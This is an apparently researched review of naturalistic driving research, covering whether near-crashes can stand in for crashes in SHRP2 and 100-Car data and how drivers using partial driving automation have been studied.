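Adding near-crashes to crashes lowered all five estimates and made them more precise. For lighting, only the combined estimate has an interval that excludes 1. Guo and colleagues conclude that including near-crashes biases the results in a consistent direction, so researchers can treat a combined odds ratio as a lower bound. If near-crashes and crashes together suggest that a behavior triples the risk, its effect on crashes should be at least that large.

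That rule would be useful, but five factors from one study are not enough to establish it. It doesn't follow from the algebra either, since the combined estimate rises whenever a factor comes with more near-crashes per crash. In the 100-Car data, for example, there were about 6 near-crashes per crash in free-flowing traffic, but 27 in denser traffic that was still moving steadily. Adding near-crashes to crashes would therefore multiply the estimated risk of the denser traffic, relative to free-flowing traffic, by (1 + 27.3) ÷ (1 + 6.0), or about 4. That figure is imprecise because the denser traffic had only seven crashes, but chance is unlikely to explain the overall variation in near-crashes per crash across traffic levels.

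### How the ratio varied with age in SHRP2

SHRP2's larger numbers make the problem easier to see. *Near crash characteristics among risky drivers using the SHRP2 naturalistic driving study* (Seacrist, Douglas and colleagues, 2020) compared four age groups, counting only events where the participant was at fault.

| Age | Crashes per million miles | Near-crashes per million miles | Near-crashes per crash |
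|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 19 | 23.5 | 185.2 | 7.9 |
| 20 to 24 | 17.9 | 156.8 | 8.8 |
| 35 to 54 | 3.9 | 103.2 | 24.5 |
| 70 and over | 23.1 | 73.0 | 3.2 |

(The published ratio for ages 35 to 54 is 24.5, but the two rates give 26.5.)

The oldest drivers crashed about six times as often per mile as middle-aged drivers. When near-crashes are also counted, the oldest drivers look slightly safer, with 96.1 events per million miles compared with 107.1 for the middle-aged. The middle-aged crash rate is based on only about 22 crashes, but chance can't plausibly explain a sixfold difference.

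One reason may be that older drivers react later. In rear-end near-crashes, they braked an average of 3.0 seconds before they would have collided, compared with 4.0 seconds for the middle-aged group. If older drivers get into fewer dangerous situations but escape from a smaller share of them, they will have few near-crashes and many crashes. A researcher who treated near-crashes as equivalent to crashes would miss this pattern.

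The results for distraction were more encouraging. Seacrist and colleagues found secondary tasks equally often in crashes and near-crashes, so adding near-crashes should hardly change the odds ratio for secondary tasks as a whole. Adding them could still change the estimates for individual tasks, such as texting. The comparison also leaves out the near-crashes that VTTI's triggers missed, which probably involved distraction more often than those the triggers caught.

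### Knipling's objection

Ronald Knipling, a truck-safety consultant who had co-written the 100-Car report, rejected the whole approach in 2015. Knipling, in *Naturalistic Driving Events*, argued that nobody had shown a link between mixed sets of safety-critical events and the crashes that do most of the harm. The argument has four premises:

1. Safety research should explain harm, and a small share of crashes causes most of it. Crashes that kill or clearly injure someone make up 11 percent of police-reported crashes involving large trucks, but 80 to 90 percent of the harm.
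2. Different types of crash have different causes. In a federal study of serious truck crashes, the main reason was a sleeping truck driver in 19 percent of road departures, but in 1 percent or less of rear-end collisions.
3. Serious crashes differ from minor ones. In 2012, a passenger vehicle crossed the center line and met the truck head-on in 17.7 percent of fatal truck crashes, but in only 0.2 percent of those that caused nothing worse than property damage.
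4. Crashes have real consequences, which researchers don't choose. But researchers do choose which maneuvers count as safety-critical events and how many of each kind go into the dataset.

If all four premises are true, a mixed set of events could match the causes of serious crashes only by luck. Knipling illustrates the last premise with a study of truck drivers' working hours. To capture more fatigue, its researchers added 1,118 unintended lane departures to 1,075 other events. But an earlier study had found that drivers were doing something unrelated to driving in 77.5 percent of lane departures. The added events may have reflected distraction more than fatigue, and a different mix could have produced a different result.

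Good evidence supports the first three premises, but they also cast doubt on using most of SHRP2's crashes to study fatal ones. More than four-fifths of SHRP2's crashes were minor collisions or tire strikes, which are also surrogates for fatal crashes. The fourth premise is a little too strong, because researchers also decide what counts as a crash. For example, VTTI counts a tire clipping a curb as a crash, although it doesn't meet ISO's definition.

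For cars, Knipling used the same 100-Car data as Guo and colleagues. Single-vehicle events, including those with parked cars and objects, made up 54 percent of the crashes but 7.8 percent of the near-crashes. Traffic was light in 59 percent of the crashes and 32 percent of the near-crashes.

Knipling also compared how often each of 54 precipitating factors occurred in crashes and in near-crashes. The correlation was only 0.18, where 0 means the two sets of counts are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. The counts in Guo and colleagues' appendix show the same weak relationship. The most common precipitating factor in near-crashes, a vehicle ahead slowing down, began 175 near-crashes and no crashes. The most common one in crashes, the participant drifting over the right edge of the road, began 14 crashes and 21 near-crashes.

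Knipling concedes that the correlation for weather was 0.99. That figure is inflated in the same way as the R² for road surfaces, because nearly four-fifths of the crashes and of the near-crashes happened in clear weather. The 0.18 for precipitating factors is more informative because no single factor accounts for most of both kinds of event.

All of this supports the narrower claim that a mixed set of near-crashes can't represent crashes in general, but near-crashes of one type may still represent crashes of the same type. Knipling accepts that this might be true of hard braking and rear-end collisions in traffic, for example. Guo and colleagues hoped that SHRP2 would be large enough to find constant ratios between near-crashes and crashes within such narrow groups.

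Their own data suggest that sorting by type may not be enough. Among conflicts with a vehicle ahead, there were about 42 near-crashes per crash on dry roads and fewer than 7 on other surfaces. Knipling would go further and weight near-crashes so that their circumstances match those of the serious crashes researchers want to explain. Weighting could correct for the excess of near-crashes on dry roads, but it couldn't make up for a type of event missing from the near-crash data.

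### Is a missing reaction part of the cause?

Drivers reacted to the danger in 66 percent of the 100-Car crashes and 95 percent of the near-crashes. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, the driver failed to react in 9 of 14 crashes and in none of 377 near-crashes. Seacrist and colleagues found a similar pattern in SHRP2, where the odds of an evasive maneuver were 61 times as high in near-crashes as in crashes.

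Guo and colleagues argued that this does not violate their first condition. They defined causes as the factors that create the danger, such as a wet road or a distracted driver, and excluded "the driver's last response to avoid a crash". On this view, a crash and a near-crash can have the same cause even though only one of the drivers braked in time.

Knipling replied that crash investigators do treat a missing or faulty reaction as a cause. Three of the four main kinds of driver error in the classic Indiana study of crash causes involve such a reaction: the driver is asleep or ill, fails to notice the danger, or responds badly. These three accounted for 65 percent of the known driver errors in the federal truck study and 63 percent in a national study of crashes.

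Knipling has the better argument on drowsiness and distraction. Both can create a danger, as when a driver drifts out of the lane, but they can also stop a driver from responding to one. A near-crash usually requires somebody to respond in time, so near-crashes will underrepresent drivers too sleepy or distracted to respond. This would explain why the odds ratio for drowsiness fell from 7.12 to 4.32 when near-crashes were added. Guo and colleagues' reply works better for a factor that creates danger without affecting the driver's response, such as another driver pulling out suddenly.

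In truck studies, safety-critical events can greatly understate how often falling asleep causes crashes. In one naturalistic study, a sleeping driver was the main reason for 1 of 915 safety-critical events, or 0.1 percent, compared with 3.8 percent of serious truck crashes. Another study found the fewest events in the hours before dawn, when crashes caused by drivers falling asleep are most common. Someone who used the event rate to measure fatigue would wrongly conclude that truck drivers are least tired during those hours.

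### A coefficient mistaken for a correlation

Knipling mistakenly reports a "modest" correlation of 0.21 between the numbers of crashes and near-crashes that individual drivers had in the 100-Car study. In Guo and colleagues' report, 0.21 is a coefficient from a Poisson regression, a model for counts of rare events. Each additional near-crash therefore multiplies a driver's expected number of crashes by *e*^0.21, or 1.23. A driver with five more near-crashes than another would be expected to have about 2.9 times as many crashes.

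The 0.21 is a regression coefficient, not a correlation, so it doesn't show how closely the two counts follow each other and can't be compared with the 0.18 for precipitating factors. A coefficient of 0.21 can describe a large difference in risk, even though a correlation of that size would be weak.

The mistake barely weakens Knipling's main argument. Researchers could use near-crashes to identify people who crash often without learning why they crash. As Knipling points out, a single trait, such as a tendency to speed, could cause both crashes and near-crashes.

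### Extrapolating from near-crashes to crashes

Researchers can also test whether crashes look like the extreme end of the near-crashes by using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the size of a flood worse than any on record. They need a continuous measure of how close each event came to a crash, such as the shortest time-to-collision. They fit a curve to the closest calls and extend it to zero, where the vehicles touch.

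Suppose a study has 320 near-crashes with a time-to-collision below 1 second, 160 below 0.8 seconds, 80 below 0.6 and 40 below 0.4 (the numbers are invented). The count halves with each 0.2-second reduction, so if the pattern continues, there should be 20 events below 0.2 seconds and 10 at zero, which would be crashes. If the study recorded about 10 crashes, they could be near-crashes that went slightly further, but if it recorded 40, many probably arose in some other way. Real analyses fit more flexible curves, but they also assume the pattern continues beyond the near-crashes.

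Jonasson and Rootzén (2014), in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, developed two methods from this theory and applied them to the 100-Car data. Both methods showed a "severe discrepancy" between crashes in which the participant's car struck the vehicle ahead and near-crashes in which it almost did. The failure of drivers who crashed to react is a plausible reason. If most of them never braked, while every driver in the near-crashes took action, there is little reason to expect the crashes to continue the pattern of the near-crashes.

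Jonasson and Rootzén concluded that these particular crashes, rather than the near-crashes, had little relevance for improving safety. This conclusion is less surprising given that 11 of the study's 15 crashes with a vehicle ahead were too minor for anyone to report to the police. Near-crashes at higher speeds may be more informative about serious collisions than bumps in slow traffic are, but this is hard to confirm with so few serious crashes for comparison.

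The method has worked better in other studies. In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung used near-collisions from 250,000 kilometers of test driving to estimate how often rear-end collisions would occur. The result was reasonably close to an estimate from crash statistics. According to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), Anis and colleagues combined the method with data from automated vehicles' sensors to estimate crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. But correctly predicting the number of crashes doesn't show that they have the same causes as the near-crashes. A prediction of ten crashes would be correct whether the drivers had fallen asleep or braked a little late.

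Engineers face a similar problem when they use near-crashes to test automatic emergency braking. *Can non-crash naturalistic driving data be an alternative to crash data* (Olleja, Bärgman and Lübbe, 2022) turned SHRP2 near-crashes into simulated crashes by removing the driver's response, as if the driver had been asleep. It then compared these with detailed reconstructions of rear-end crashes on German highways. Time-to-collision before the crash was similar, but impact speeds differed substantially. The simulated crashes also included far fewer cases in which a fast car caught up with a slower one from a distance. Some of the differences may reflect how American and German driving differ, but the near-crashes could not simply be used in place of serious crashes.

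### SHRP2 changed what counts as a near-crash

Guo and colleagues tested only near-crashes that met the stricter 100-Car definition, which required a maneuver close to the limits of what the vehicle could do. Their findings don't automatically apply to SHRP2, which dropped that requirement and may include milder events that resemble crashes less. The requirement was also flawed because, as McClafferty and Walker point out, the strength of an evasive maneuver is a poor guide to how urgent the situation was.

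The 100-Car study had 11 near-crashes per crash, while SHRP2 had fewer than 2 in 2016 and about 3.7 in the later version that Wali and Khattak used, even though SHRP2's looser definition of a near-crash would be expected to raise the ratio. The most likely explanation is that VTTI searched for the events differently. Its triggers in the 100-Car study also used radar, but those in SHRP2 did not, and in SHRP2 it concentrated on finding crashes. The ratio therefore depends partly on researchers' decisions, as Knipling complained, and not just on how dangerous the driving was.

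### Rating how serious a near-crash was

If the mildest near-crashes are the worst surrogates for crashes, researchers could exclude them, but they would first need a way to identify them. VTTI had long sorted crashes by damage, injury and force of impact, but near-crashes have none of these. McClafferty and Walker therefore developed a scale based on how fast the two parties approached each other and how little time remained before a collision.

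| Level | Minimum approach speed | At least one of these must also apply |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | 30 mph | Approach speed of 50 mph or more, or time-to-collision of 0.5 seconds or less |
| 2, high | 15 mph | Approach speed of 35 mph or more, or time-to-collision of 1 second or less |
| 3, moderate | None | Approach speed of 15 mph or more, or time-to-collision of 1.5 seconds or less |
| 4, lower | None | No further condition; includes most events that could only have led to a curb strike or a collision with a small animal |

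Raters can move an event up a severity level if one party is especially vulnerable, such as a pedestrian in front of a car. They ignore distraction, drowsiness and weather except when these affect speed or timing. This helps research on causes, because a rater who gave distracted drivers higher ratings would create an artificial link between distraction and severity.

The minimum speeds keep slow events from receiving high ratings. In one SHRP2 near-crash, the cars were half a meter apart and 0.17 seconds from touching. But they had approached each other at about 10 mph, so the event was rated moderate.

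Three experienced coders tested the scale, rating each event separately. They first rated 76 near-crashes by instinct, with only brief labels to guide them, and then used successive versions of the written rules.

| Test | Near-crashes | All three gave the same level | At least two gave the same level | All within one level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By instinct | 76 | 22% | 75% | 66% |
| First full rules | 32 | 9% | 66% | 53% |
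| Revised rules | 32 | 25% | 94% | 75% |
| Final test | 100 | 32% | 85% | 77% |

McClafferty and Walker regard the last two rows as good evidence that coders can use the scale reliably, which seems generous. If three people picked among four levels at random, at least two would agree about 63 percent of the time, and all three would be within one level of each other about 34 percent of the time. The coders did much better than that, but they still disagreed on two-thirds of the events in the final test. Agreement was worst when a vehicle was backing up or a pedestrian or cyclist was involved, partly because the cameras and radar often captured these events poorly.

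Even one of the examples for training coders appears to be misrated. A car approached a stopped vehicle at about 32 mph and came within 0.86 seconds of hitting it. The guide rates this "critical," but under the written rules it should be "high." VTTI recommends that a second person review every rating, which should catch some of these mistakes.

McClafferty and Walker also warn against matching near-crash severity levels to those for crashes. A critical near-crash would not necessarily have become a severe crash, since nobody can know exactly how the vehicles would have hit each other or who would have been hurt.

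### The 2026 re-evaluation

In July 2026, VTTI returned to the question of whether near-crashes can stand in for crashes, using severity ratings for 2,000 SHRP2 near-crashes. According to the report from the National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence, the researchers compared the rated near-crashes with crashes at the four severity levels. They used baselines to check whether each level of near-crash looked more like normal driving or a safety-critical event. They also used random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, to test how well key variables predicted the outcomes.

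The center concludes that near-crashes of high and moderate severity are a "practical and validated alternative" for studying crash risk. Limiting the claim by severity is more careful than treating all near-crashes alike, and it makes sense to separate close calls at high speed from mild ones. But even if near-crashes resemble crashes overall, the ratio of near-crashes to crashes may differ from one behavior to another. A researcher who wants an odds ratio for drowsiness still has to check whether drowsiness is as common in the selected near-crashes as in the crashes.

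The center leaves the most extreme crashes to future research. Knipling cared most about these crashes because they cause most of the deaths and injuries. They are also the hardest to test, because SHRP2 captured so few.

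## Why coded seconds around events could not describe driving with partial automation

The dispute over near-crashes is about how best to explain crashes. Researchers who study partial automation also want to know what drivers do during long stretches in which the car steers, controls its own speed and nothing goes wrong. Fridman and colleagues argued in 2017 that SHRP2's method could not tell them, and that coding selected epochs by hand was "no longer sufficient". Their argument combines four claims:

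1. The behavior they wanted to study doesn't produce sudden deceleration. It includes when drivers switch the automation on, how long they leave it on and where they look in the meantime.
2. This behavior unfolds over whole trips, so epochs of a few seconds, or even minutes, are too short.
3. Researchers can't know which moments matter until they have examined the whole record.
4. There is far too much video for people to code by hand.

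### Which limits come from the method

SHRP2 is almost no use for studying partial automation because its cars didn't have it. The method has separate faults in how VTTI selected moments from the recordings and how its staff coded them.

| Limit | In SHRP2 | Could researchers fix it with the same recordings? |
|---|---|---|
| What the cars could show | Essentially no partial automation, and no signal for whether such a system was on | No |
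| Which moments VTTI selected | Mostly moments of abrupt motion, plus random baselines | Yes, because the cameras ran for nearly the whole trip |
| How people coded those moments | By hand, for a few seconds each | Yes, with more labor or with computers, where the video is clear enough |

If VTTI had put its recorders in Teslas but kept its triggers and coding rules, it would have filmed the right drivers but missed most of what the MIT team wanted to know. Researchers could learn a lot about ordinary driving by using software to track every driver's eyes through all of SHRP2's video, but they would learn nothing about how drivers supervise automation.

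### Quiet behavior sets off no trigger

Switching on partial automation doesn't jolt the car. If the driver then looks at a phone for 20 seconds while the car stays in its lane, the accelerometer records a smooth highway drive.

All of VTTI's triggers depended on abrupt motion or the activation of an emergency system, so none of them would have flagged this driver.

The triggers could still find some of the automation's failures. If the system doesn't slow for a stopped truck and the driver brakes at 0.7 g, the hard-braking trigger flags the moment. But that trigger would miss cases where the driver saw the truck early and took over smoothly, and researchers need those cases for comparison.

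### When the car does the braking

Automation creates another problem for deceleration triggers, though this is an inference from how the systems work, not part of the MIT argument. In a car without automation, hard braking usually means that the driver noticed something and responded. When the system controls the speed, the car may brake while the driver does nothing.

Adaptive cruise control can usually brake at only about 0.3 g, according to *Drivers’ response to attentional demand in automated driving* (Morando, 2019), a doctoral thesis from Chalmers University of Technology. SHRP2's main trigger would miss this braking because its threshold was 0.65 g, more than twice as high. On freeways, where adaptive cruise control is most useful, SHRP2 used a threshold of about 0.3 g, which might flag the system's hardest braking. But the deceleration would look the same whether the driver was watching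 the road or asleep.

The system can also make hard braking unnecessary by keeping a longer gap to the car ahead. Morando cites evidence that adaptive cruise control reduces critical situations in this way, even though drivers watch the road less when they use it. A low number of near-crashes could therefore mean that drivers were attentive, or that the system made up for their inattention.

This can distort estimates of risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that looking away doubles the rate of near-crashes with or without automation, that automation cuts the rate by four-fifths, and that drivers look away three times as much when they use it.

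| | Hours | Near-crashes | Per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation off, looking ahead | 90,000 | 900 | 10 |
| Automation off, looking away | 10,000 | 200 | 20 |
| Automation on, looking ahead | 70,000 | 140 | 2 |
| Automation on, looking away | 30,000 | 120 | 4 |
| All driving, looking ahead | 160,000 | 1,040 | 6.5 |
| All driving, looking away | 40,000 | 320 | 8 |

An analyst who didn't know when the automation was on would compare 8 with 6.5 and conclude that looking away raises the risk by 23 percent, when looking away doubles it. Looking away seems safer than it is because so much of it happens while the automation is preventing near-crashes. Analyzing the two kinds of driving separately gives the right answer, but this is possible only if the car recorded when the automation was on.

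### Did earlier researchers ignore ordinary driving?

Fridman and colleagues wrote that earlier studies concentrated on crashes and near-crashes and left "the vast remainder of driving data unprocessed and un-analyzed". This is true when measured in hours. Miao, Zhang and Flannagan (2020), of the University of Michigan, make a similar complaint in *Driver Behavior Extraction from Videos in Naturalistic Driving Datasets with 3D ConvNets* and estimate that the most-used coding of SHRP2's video covers about 200 hours. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) puts the whole collection at more than 1 million hours, so that coding covers about 0.02 percent of it.

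(Miao and colleagues give a total of 35 million hours, which can't be right. Each of the roughly 3,400 drivers would have had to drive day and night for more than a year. They may have confused hours with miles.)

Even 200 hours overstates how much driving was coded for secondary tasks. Most of that total comes from counting each baseline as a 20-second clip, but coders looked for secondary tasks in only the last six seconds. Those six-second windows add up to about 54 hours.

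VTTI's coders also analyzed ordinary driving. They coded 32,586 baselines, nearly eight for every crash or near-crash in the 2016 data. VTTI drew the baselines at random, so researchers can learn a lot about the whole collection from a small sample, just as pollsters can learn about a country from a few thousand voters.

For example, Morando cites a finding that drivers look away from the road ahead about 15 percent of the time in routine driving. If coders checked one moment in each of 20,000 random baselines and found the same share, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 14.5 to 15.5 percent. It would be somewhat wider in practice, because baselines from the same driver resemble each other. Coding the other million hours would hardly improve the estimate.

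Researchers had already used random epochs to study glances before SHRP2's data were ready. The 100-Car data include 4,816 random six-second baseline epochs in which people coded the driver's glances frame by frame, according to *What Can Be Predicted from Six Seconds of Driver Glances?* They total only about eight hours, but they cover driving in which nothing went wrong. Random samples like these can show how common a behavior is, so the MIT criticism is unfair on that point. It is stronger for questions about how long a behavior lasts or how it develops.

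### What a six-second epoch can't show

Suppose three drivers each use partial automation for an hour, and each looks away from the road for six minutes in total (these numbers are also invented). They divide that time differently.

| | Driver A | Driver B | Driver C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-second glances away | 360 | 240 | 240 |
| Longer lapses | None | Six of 20 seconds | Five of 8 seconds and one of 80 seconds |
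| Share of time looking away | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Six-second epochs spent entirely looking away | None | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Longest lapse | 1 second | 20 seconds | 80 seconds |

With enough random six-second epochs, researchers would correctly find that all three drivers look away 10 percent of the time. They could also tell driver A from the others, because only B and C ever look away for an entire epoch.

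Coders could not tell driver B from driver C, however many six-second epochs they coded. For an epoch to fit inside a 20-second lapse, it must start within the first 14 seconds, so driver B's six lapses give 84 seconds of possible starting times. Driver C's five 8-second lapses give 2 seconds each and the 80-second lapse gives 74, which also makes 84. Because both drivers have six lapses, an epoch is also as likely to include the start or end of a lapse for driver B as for driver C, provided that the lapses are well separated.

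The researchers could calculate that both drivers' longer lapses average 20 seconds, but they would never learn that driver C once looked away for 80 seconds. A car at 65 mph travels nearly a mile and a half in that time.

SHRP2's cameras kept recording after the six-second epoch ended, so a coder who found a driver looking away for the whole epoch could have kept watching until the driver looked back. VTTI's coding rules didn't require this.

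### A change ten minutes after engagement

Random epochs are also a poor way to find out whether drivers become less attentive the longer the automation is on. If drivers looked away 10 percent of the time in the first ten minutes and 20 percent after that, and half of all automated driving fell into each period, random epochs would give an average of 15 percent, the same as if drivers looked away 15 percent of the time throughout.

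If the car records when the automation is on, researchers can sort the epochs by how long the automation has been on. But sorting them this way doesn't show whether individual drivers change during a trip. Suppose people look away 10 percent of the time on short commutes and 20 percent on long trips on empty highways, and neither figure changes during the trip. Epochs from the first ten minutes would come from both kinds of trip, while later ones would come only from the long trips, so looking away would appear to increase with time.

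To rule this out, researchers have to compare early and late minutes of the same stretch of automated driving. SHRP2's balanced sample has only about six baselines per driver, spread over months or years, so two baselines would almost never fall in the same stretch. The MIT argument for studying whole trips is most convincing here.

Studying whole trips doesn't always require watching video, though. Fridman and colleagues wanted to know when, where and for how long drivers use the automation. If the car logs its position and the state of the system, researchers can answer these questions with a simple program. They need the video to find out what the driver was doing meanwhile.

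### Do researchers have to examine everything first?

Fridman and colleagues believed that researchers could learn which parts of the data to study closely, and which triggers would find representative moments, "only by looking at the entirety of the data." They cite Knipling, among others, in support. Knipling's objection to mixed sets of safety-critical events helps their case because it shows how much a result can depend on which events researchers collect.

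The claim is overstated for common behavior, which a random sample will reveal without anyone examining the rest of the data, but it is much stronger for rare behavior. Suppose a brief, important moment occurs once in every 1,000 hours of driving. It would have happened about 1,000 times in SHRP2, but the six-second windows of all 32,586 baselines together would have only about a 5 percent chance of including even one instance. If the moment also involved no sudden motion, the triggers would miss it too.

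But a program run on every frame still detects only what it was designed to detect. One that tracks where drivers look won't reveal that a driver has misunderstood a symbol on the dashboard. Somebody must first suspect that such misunderstandings matter and find a way to detect them. Fridman and colleagues partly acknowledge this, since they expected to process the video several times as they learned what to look for. Researchers using their approach still have to guess at first what to look for, though they can revise that guess more easily.

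A complete record of how some people drive may also not represent how others drive. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* makes this objection to the MIT study, which recruited some Tesla owners through online forums. Owners who are enthusiastic about the technology and know researchers are filming them may supervise it unusually carefully. Analyzing more of their driving wouldn't correct for this. SHRP2 also relied on volunteers, but it didn't recruit them from one carmaker's enthusiasts.

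### The cost of coding every frame

In a later update of their paper, Fridman and colleagues report 2.2 billion frames of video of drivers' faces. The cameras normally recorded 30 frames per second, so one can estimate how long people would need to code all the glances.

The best guide to coding speed is *Semi-Automated Annotation of Discrete States in Large Video Datasets* (Fridman and Reimer, 2016), by two members of the same team. It reports that coding 150 hours of face video took 6,000 hours of labor, or 40 hours for every hour of video. Two people coded each glance and a third settled disagreements. The estimate below also uses VTTI's limit of six hours of coding a day for experienced staff.

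| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the video | 2.2 billion frames ÷ 30 per second | About 20,400 hours |
| Labor | 40 hours for each hour of video | About 815,000 hours |
| Coder-days | 6 hours a day | About 136,000 |
| Time for 100 coders | 250 working days a year | About 5.4 years |

The cameras sometimes dropped to 15 frames per second in poor light, and the software then repeated frames to keep the videos at 30. If the count of 2.2 billion frames excludes the repeated ones, the video is longer than 20,400 hours. It is unlikely to be much longer, because the cars covered 511,638 miles, and at 20,400 hours their average speed is already only 25 mph.

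Fridman and colleagues were clearly right that people could not code the entire collection by hand. Even watching the face video once at normal speed, without coding anything, would take about 3,400 coder-days. They also point out that glances are among the least laborious things to code. Marking the road, the vehicles and the pedestrians in every frame would take far more work.

Their case is weaker for the driving they most wanted to study. They say the car was driving itself for "hundreds of hours". If coding glances takes 40 hours of labor per hour of driving, 500 such hours would take 20,000 hours to code, a little more than twice the estimated time for coding SHRP2's events and baselines in 2016. The work would be expensive, but 100 coders could finish it in about seven weeks.

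People have coded long periods of driving by hand before. Miao and colleagues used video from a 2009 test of warning systems in which 108 people each drove for 12 days with the systems turned off. Researchers had already marked all phone use throughout those days. But coding one behavior continuously is much less work than filling in dozens of variables.

Computers can also do part of the work. A driver's gaze usually stays in one place for many frames in a row, so Fridman and Reimer's program looks for the moments when it changes. The program labels frames itself when its confidence is high and passes the rest to people. It reduced the labor 13-fold with 99.1 percent accuracy, or 84-fold with 91.2 percent accuracy.

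If the program worked equally well on all of the MIT face video, the labor would fall to about 63,000 hours at the higher accuracy and 9,700 at the lower. The lower figure is close to what SHRP2's coding took, but it comes with an error rate of nearly 9 percent, which is a serious problem when drivers look away only about 15 percent of the time.

Programs may also have trouble measuring how long a behavior lasts. Miao and colleagues trained a program to detect phone use. When it labeled a stretch of video as a phone conversation, the driver was talking on the phone for an average of 86 percent of that stretch. For stretches labeled as handling a phone, the average was 71 percent. But the program was weak at detecting exactly when the behavior began and ended, and researchers would need those times to measure a long lapse.

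### Choosing epochs by what the automation is doing

Researchers can keep short epochs without relying on sudden motion to find them. If the car records when the automation switches on, switches off or brakes, a program can use any of these events as a trigger.

Tivesten, Morando and Victor (2015), in *The timecourse of driver visual attention in naturalistic driving*, selected stretches of motorway driving in which adaptive cruise control braked at 3 meters per second squared (about 0.3 g) or more, stretches in which it kept a steady speed, and stretches in which the driver braked. This separates the car's braking from the driver's, which an accelerometer can't do alone.

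The MIT team also used epochs. The database that Fridman and colleagues described in 2017 has tables for different kinds of epoch, such as periods of Autopilot use. They wrote that manual annotation and expert review "remain valuable", and they thanked their own annotation teams. They therefore seem to have objected to relying on hand-coded epochs chosen for abrupt motion while leaving the rest of the trip unexamined.

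Later work on the MIT recordings used both epochs and human coders on a large scale. For *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, people annotated 18,928 epochs in which Autopilot disengaged. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* used 290 epochs in which the driver switched Autopilot off. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) studied cases in which a different system, Cadillac's Super Cruise, disengaged by itself.

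Epochs around a disengagement can also miss lapses in attention. If driver C looks away for 80 seconds and then looks back while the automation is still on, the system's state never changes, so no trigger based on that state will flag the lapse. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* partly avoids this problem by also coding periods of steady use between engagement and disengagement, which let researchers test whether attention fades gradually. But to find the longest lapses, they would still have to track the driver's gaze the whole time the automation is on.

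## How drivers using partial automation have been studied since

Since SHRP2, researchers at VTTI, MIT and the insurers' research group IIHS have recorded several hundred people using partial automation. They have used three methods to choose which moments to study.

| What researchers look for | What they can learn | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes and near-crashes | Whether events are more frequent with the automation on | Inattention that has no consequences |
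| Moments when the automation switches off or issues an alert | How drivers take back control | Lapses during steady use |
| Use over whole trips or weeks | How much people use the automation and how their habits change | Crash risk, because the samples are small |

All three require a record of when the automation was on. VTTI had only limited access to the signals on newer cars' networks, so it often pointed a camera at the dashboard and trained a program to read the icons.

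### Crashes and near-crashes in newer cars

*Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (Russell, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) describes an early study of this kind, which NHTSA paid for and VTTI ran in 2016 and 2017. VTTI lent ten cars, two each of five models, to 120 commuters near Washington, D.C., for four weeks each. It searched the recordings with triggers and human reviewers, much as it had in SHRP2.

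They found 5 crashes, all minor, and 66 near-crashes. In the table, the two "features" are automatic steering and automatic speed control.

| | Both features on | One feature on | None on, above 40 mph | None on, below 40 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Near-crashes | 12 | 11 | 7 | 36 |
| Miles | 70,340 | 50,454 | 42,431 | 53,360 |
| Events per 1,000 miles | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.75 |

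Russell and colleagues found no statistical relationship between the event rate and automation use. They sensibly left out driving below 40 mph, where the steering feature was generally unavailable and there were far more events per mile. If they had compared driving with both features on to all driving without automation, the automation would have appeared to prevent about 60 percent of events.

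That left 31 events, too few to show much. The rate with both features on was 1.12 times the rate with none, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.45 to 2.8, so the data are compatible with automation halving the event rate or nearly tripling it. By a rough calculation, a study of this size would detect a true doubling of the rate only about three times in ten. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 50 percent increase, the study would have needed about 230 events in the two groups, but it had 20.

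Automation also makes a near-crash harder to define. In 9 of the 12 near-crashes with both features on, the driver braked hard for a vehicle ahead, and Russell and colleagues acknowledge that the car might have handled some of these situations by itself. A driver who distrusts the system and brakes early could therefore have more recorded near-crashes than one who leaves the braking to the car.

The one crash with automation on is also hard to classify. The driver tried to enter a bus-only lane and hit the gate at low speed. Both features had been on a few seconds earlier, but the driver overrode them by braking before the impact.

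The drivers were probably safer than average, because the university's insurance rules excluded people with poor driving records. This would have reduced the number of events further.

### Opposite results from the same events

Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019) analyzed the same 71 events in *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, a report for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. They compared 24 events in which at least one feature was on with 30 in which none was, and found a significantly higher rate with automation on (p = 0.04).

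They left out 17 events because they could not determine whether the automation was on. The counts for the other groups are the same in both reports, so all 17 must come from the group without automation, which has 47 events in Russell and colleagues' table and 30 here.

Dunn and colleagues also calculated the rate per minute instead of per mile, and apparently included driving at all speeds. People mostly use automation on highways, where a car covers more miles in a minute. The two reports' figures imply an average speed of about 62 mph with automation on and 19 mph with it off. The last two rows below are recalculated from the published counts.

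| Comparison | Events with automation on | Events with automation off | Rate with automation on, relative to off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features or none, above 40 mph, per mile | 13 | 7 | 1.1 |
| Any feature or none, all speeds, per minute, without the 17 events | 24 | 30 | 2.1 |
| The same, with the 17 events | 24 | 47 | 1.3 |
| Any feature or none, all speeds, per mile, with the 17 events | 24 | 47 | 0.4 |

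Depending on these choices, automation seems to double the rate of events or to reduce it by 60 percent. Neither figure is a good estimate of automation's effect, because both compare highway driving with a mix of highway and city driving.

### A year with 50 car owners

VTTI also recorded 50 people who drove their own cars around Washington for about a year. Dunn and colleagues analyzed 30 of them. These drivers had at least one automation feature on for 24 percent of their driving time and during 45 (31 percent) of the 147 events whose automation status was known. Event rates with automation on and off did not differ significantly (p = 0.30). One driver had about 1.3 events per 1,000 minutes with automation on and 0.1 with it off, so a few people could easily change the result.

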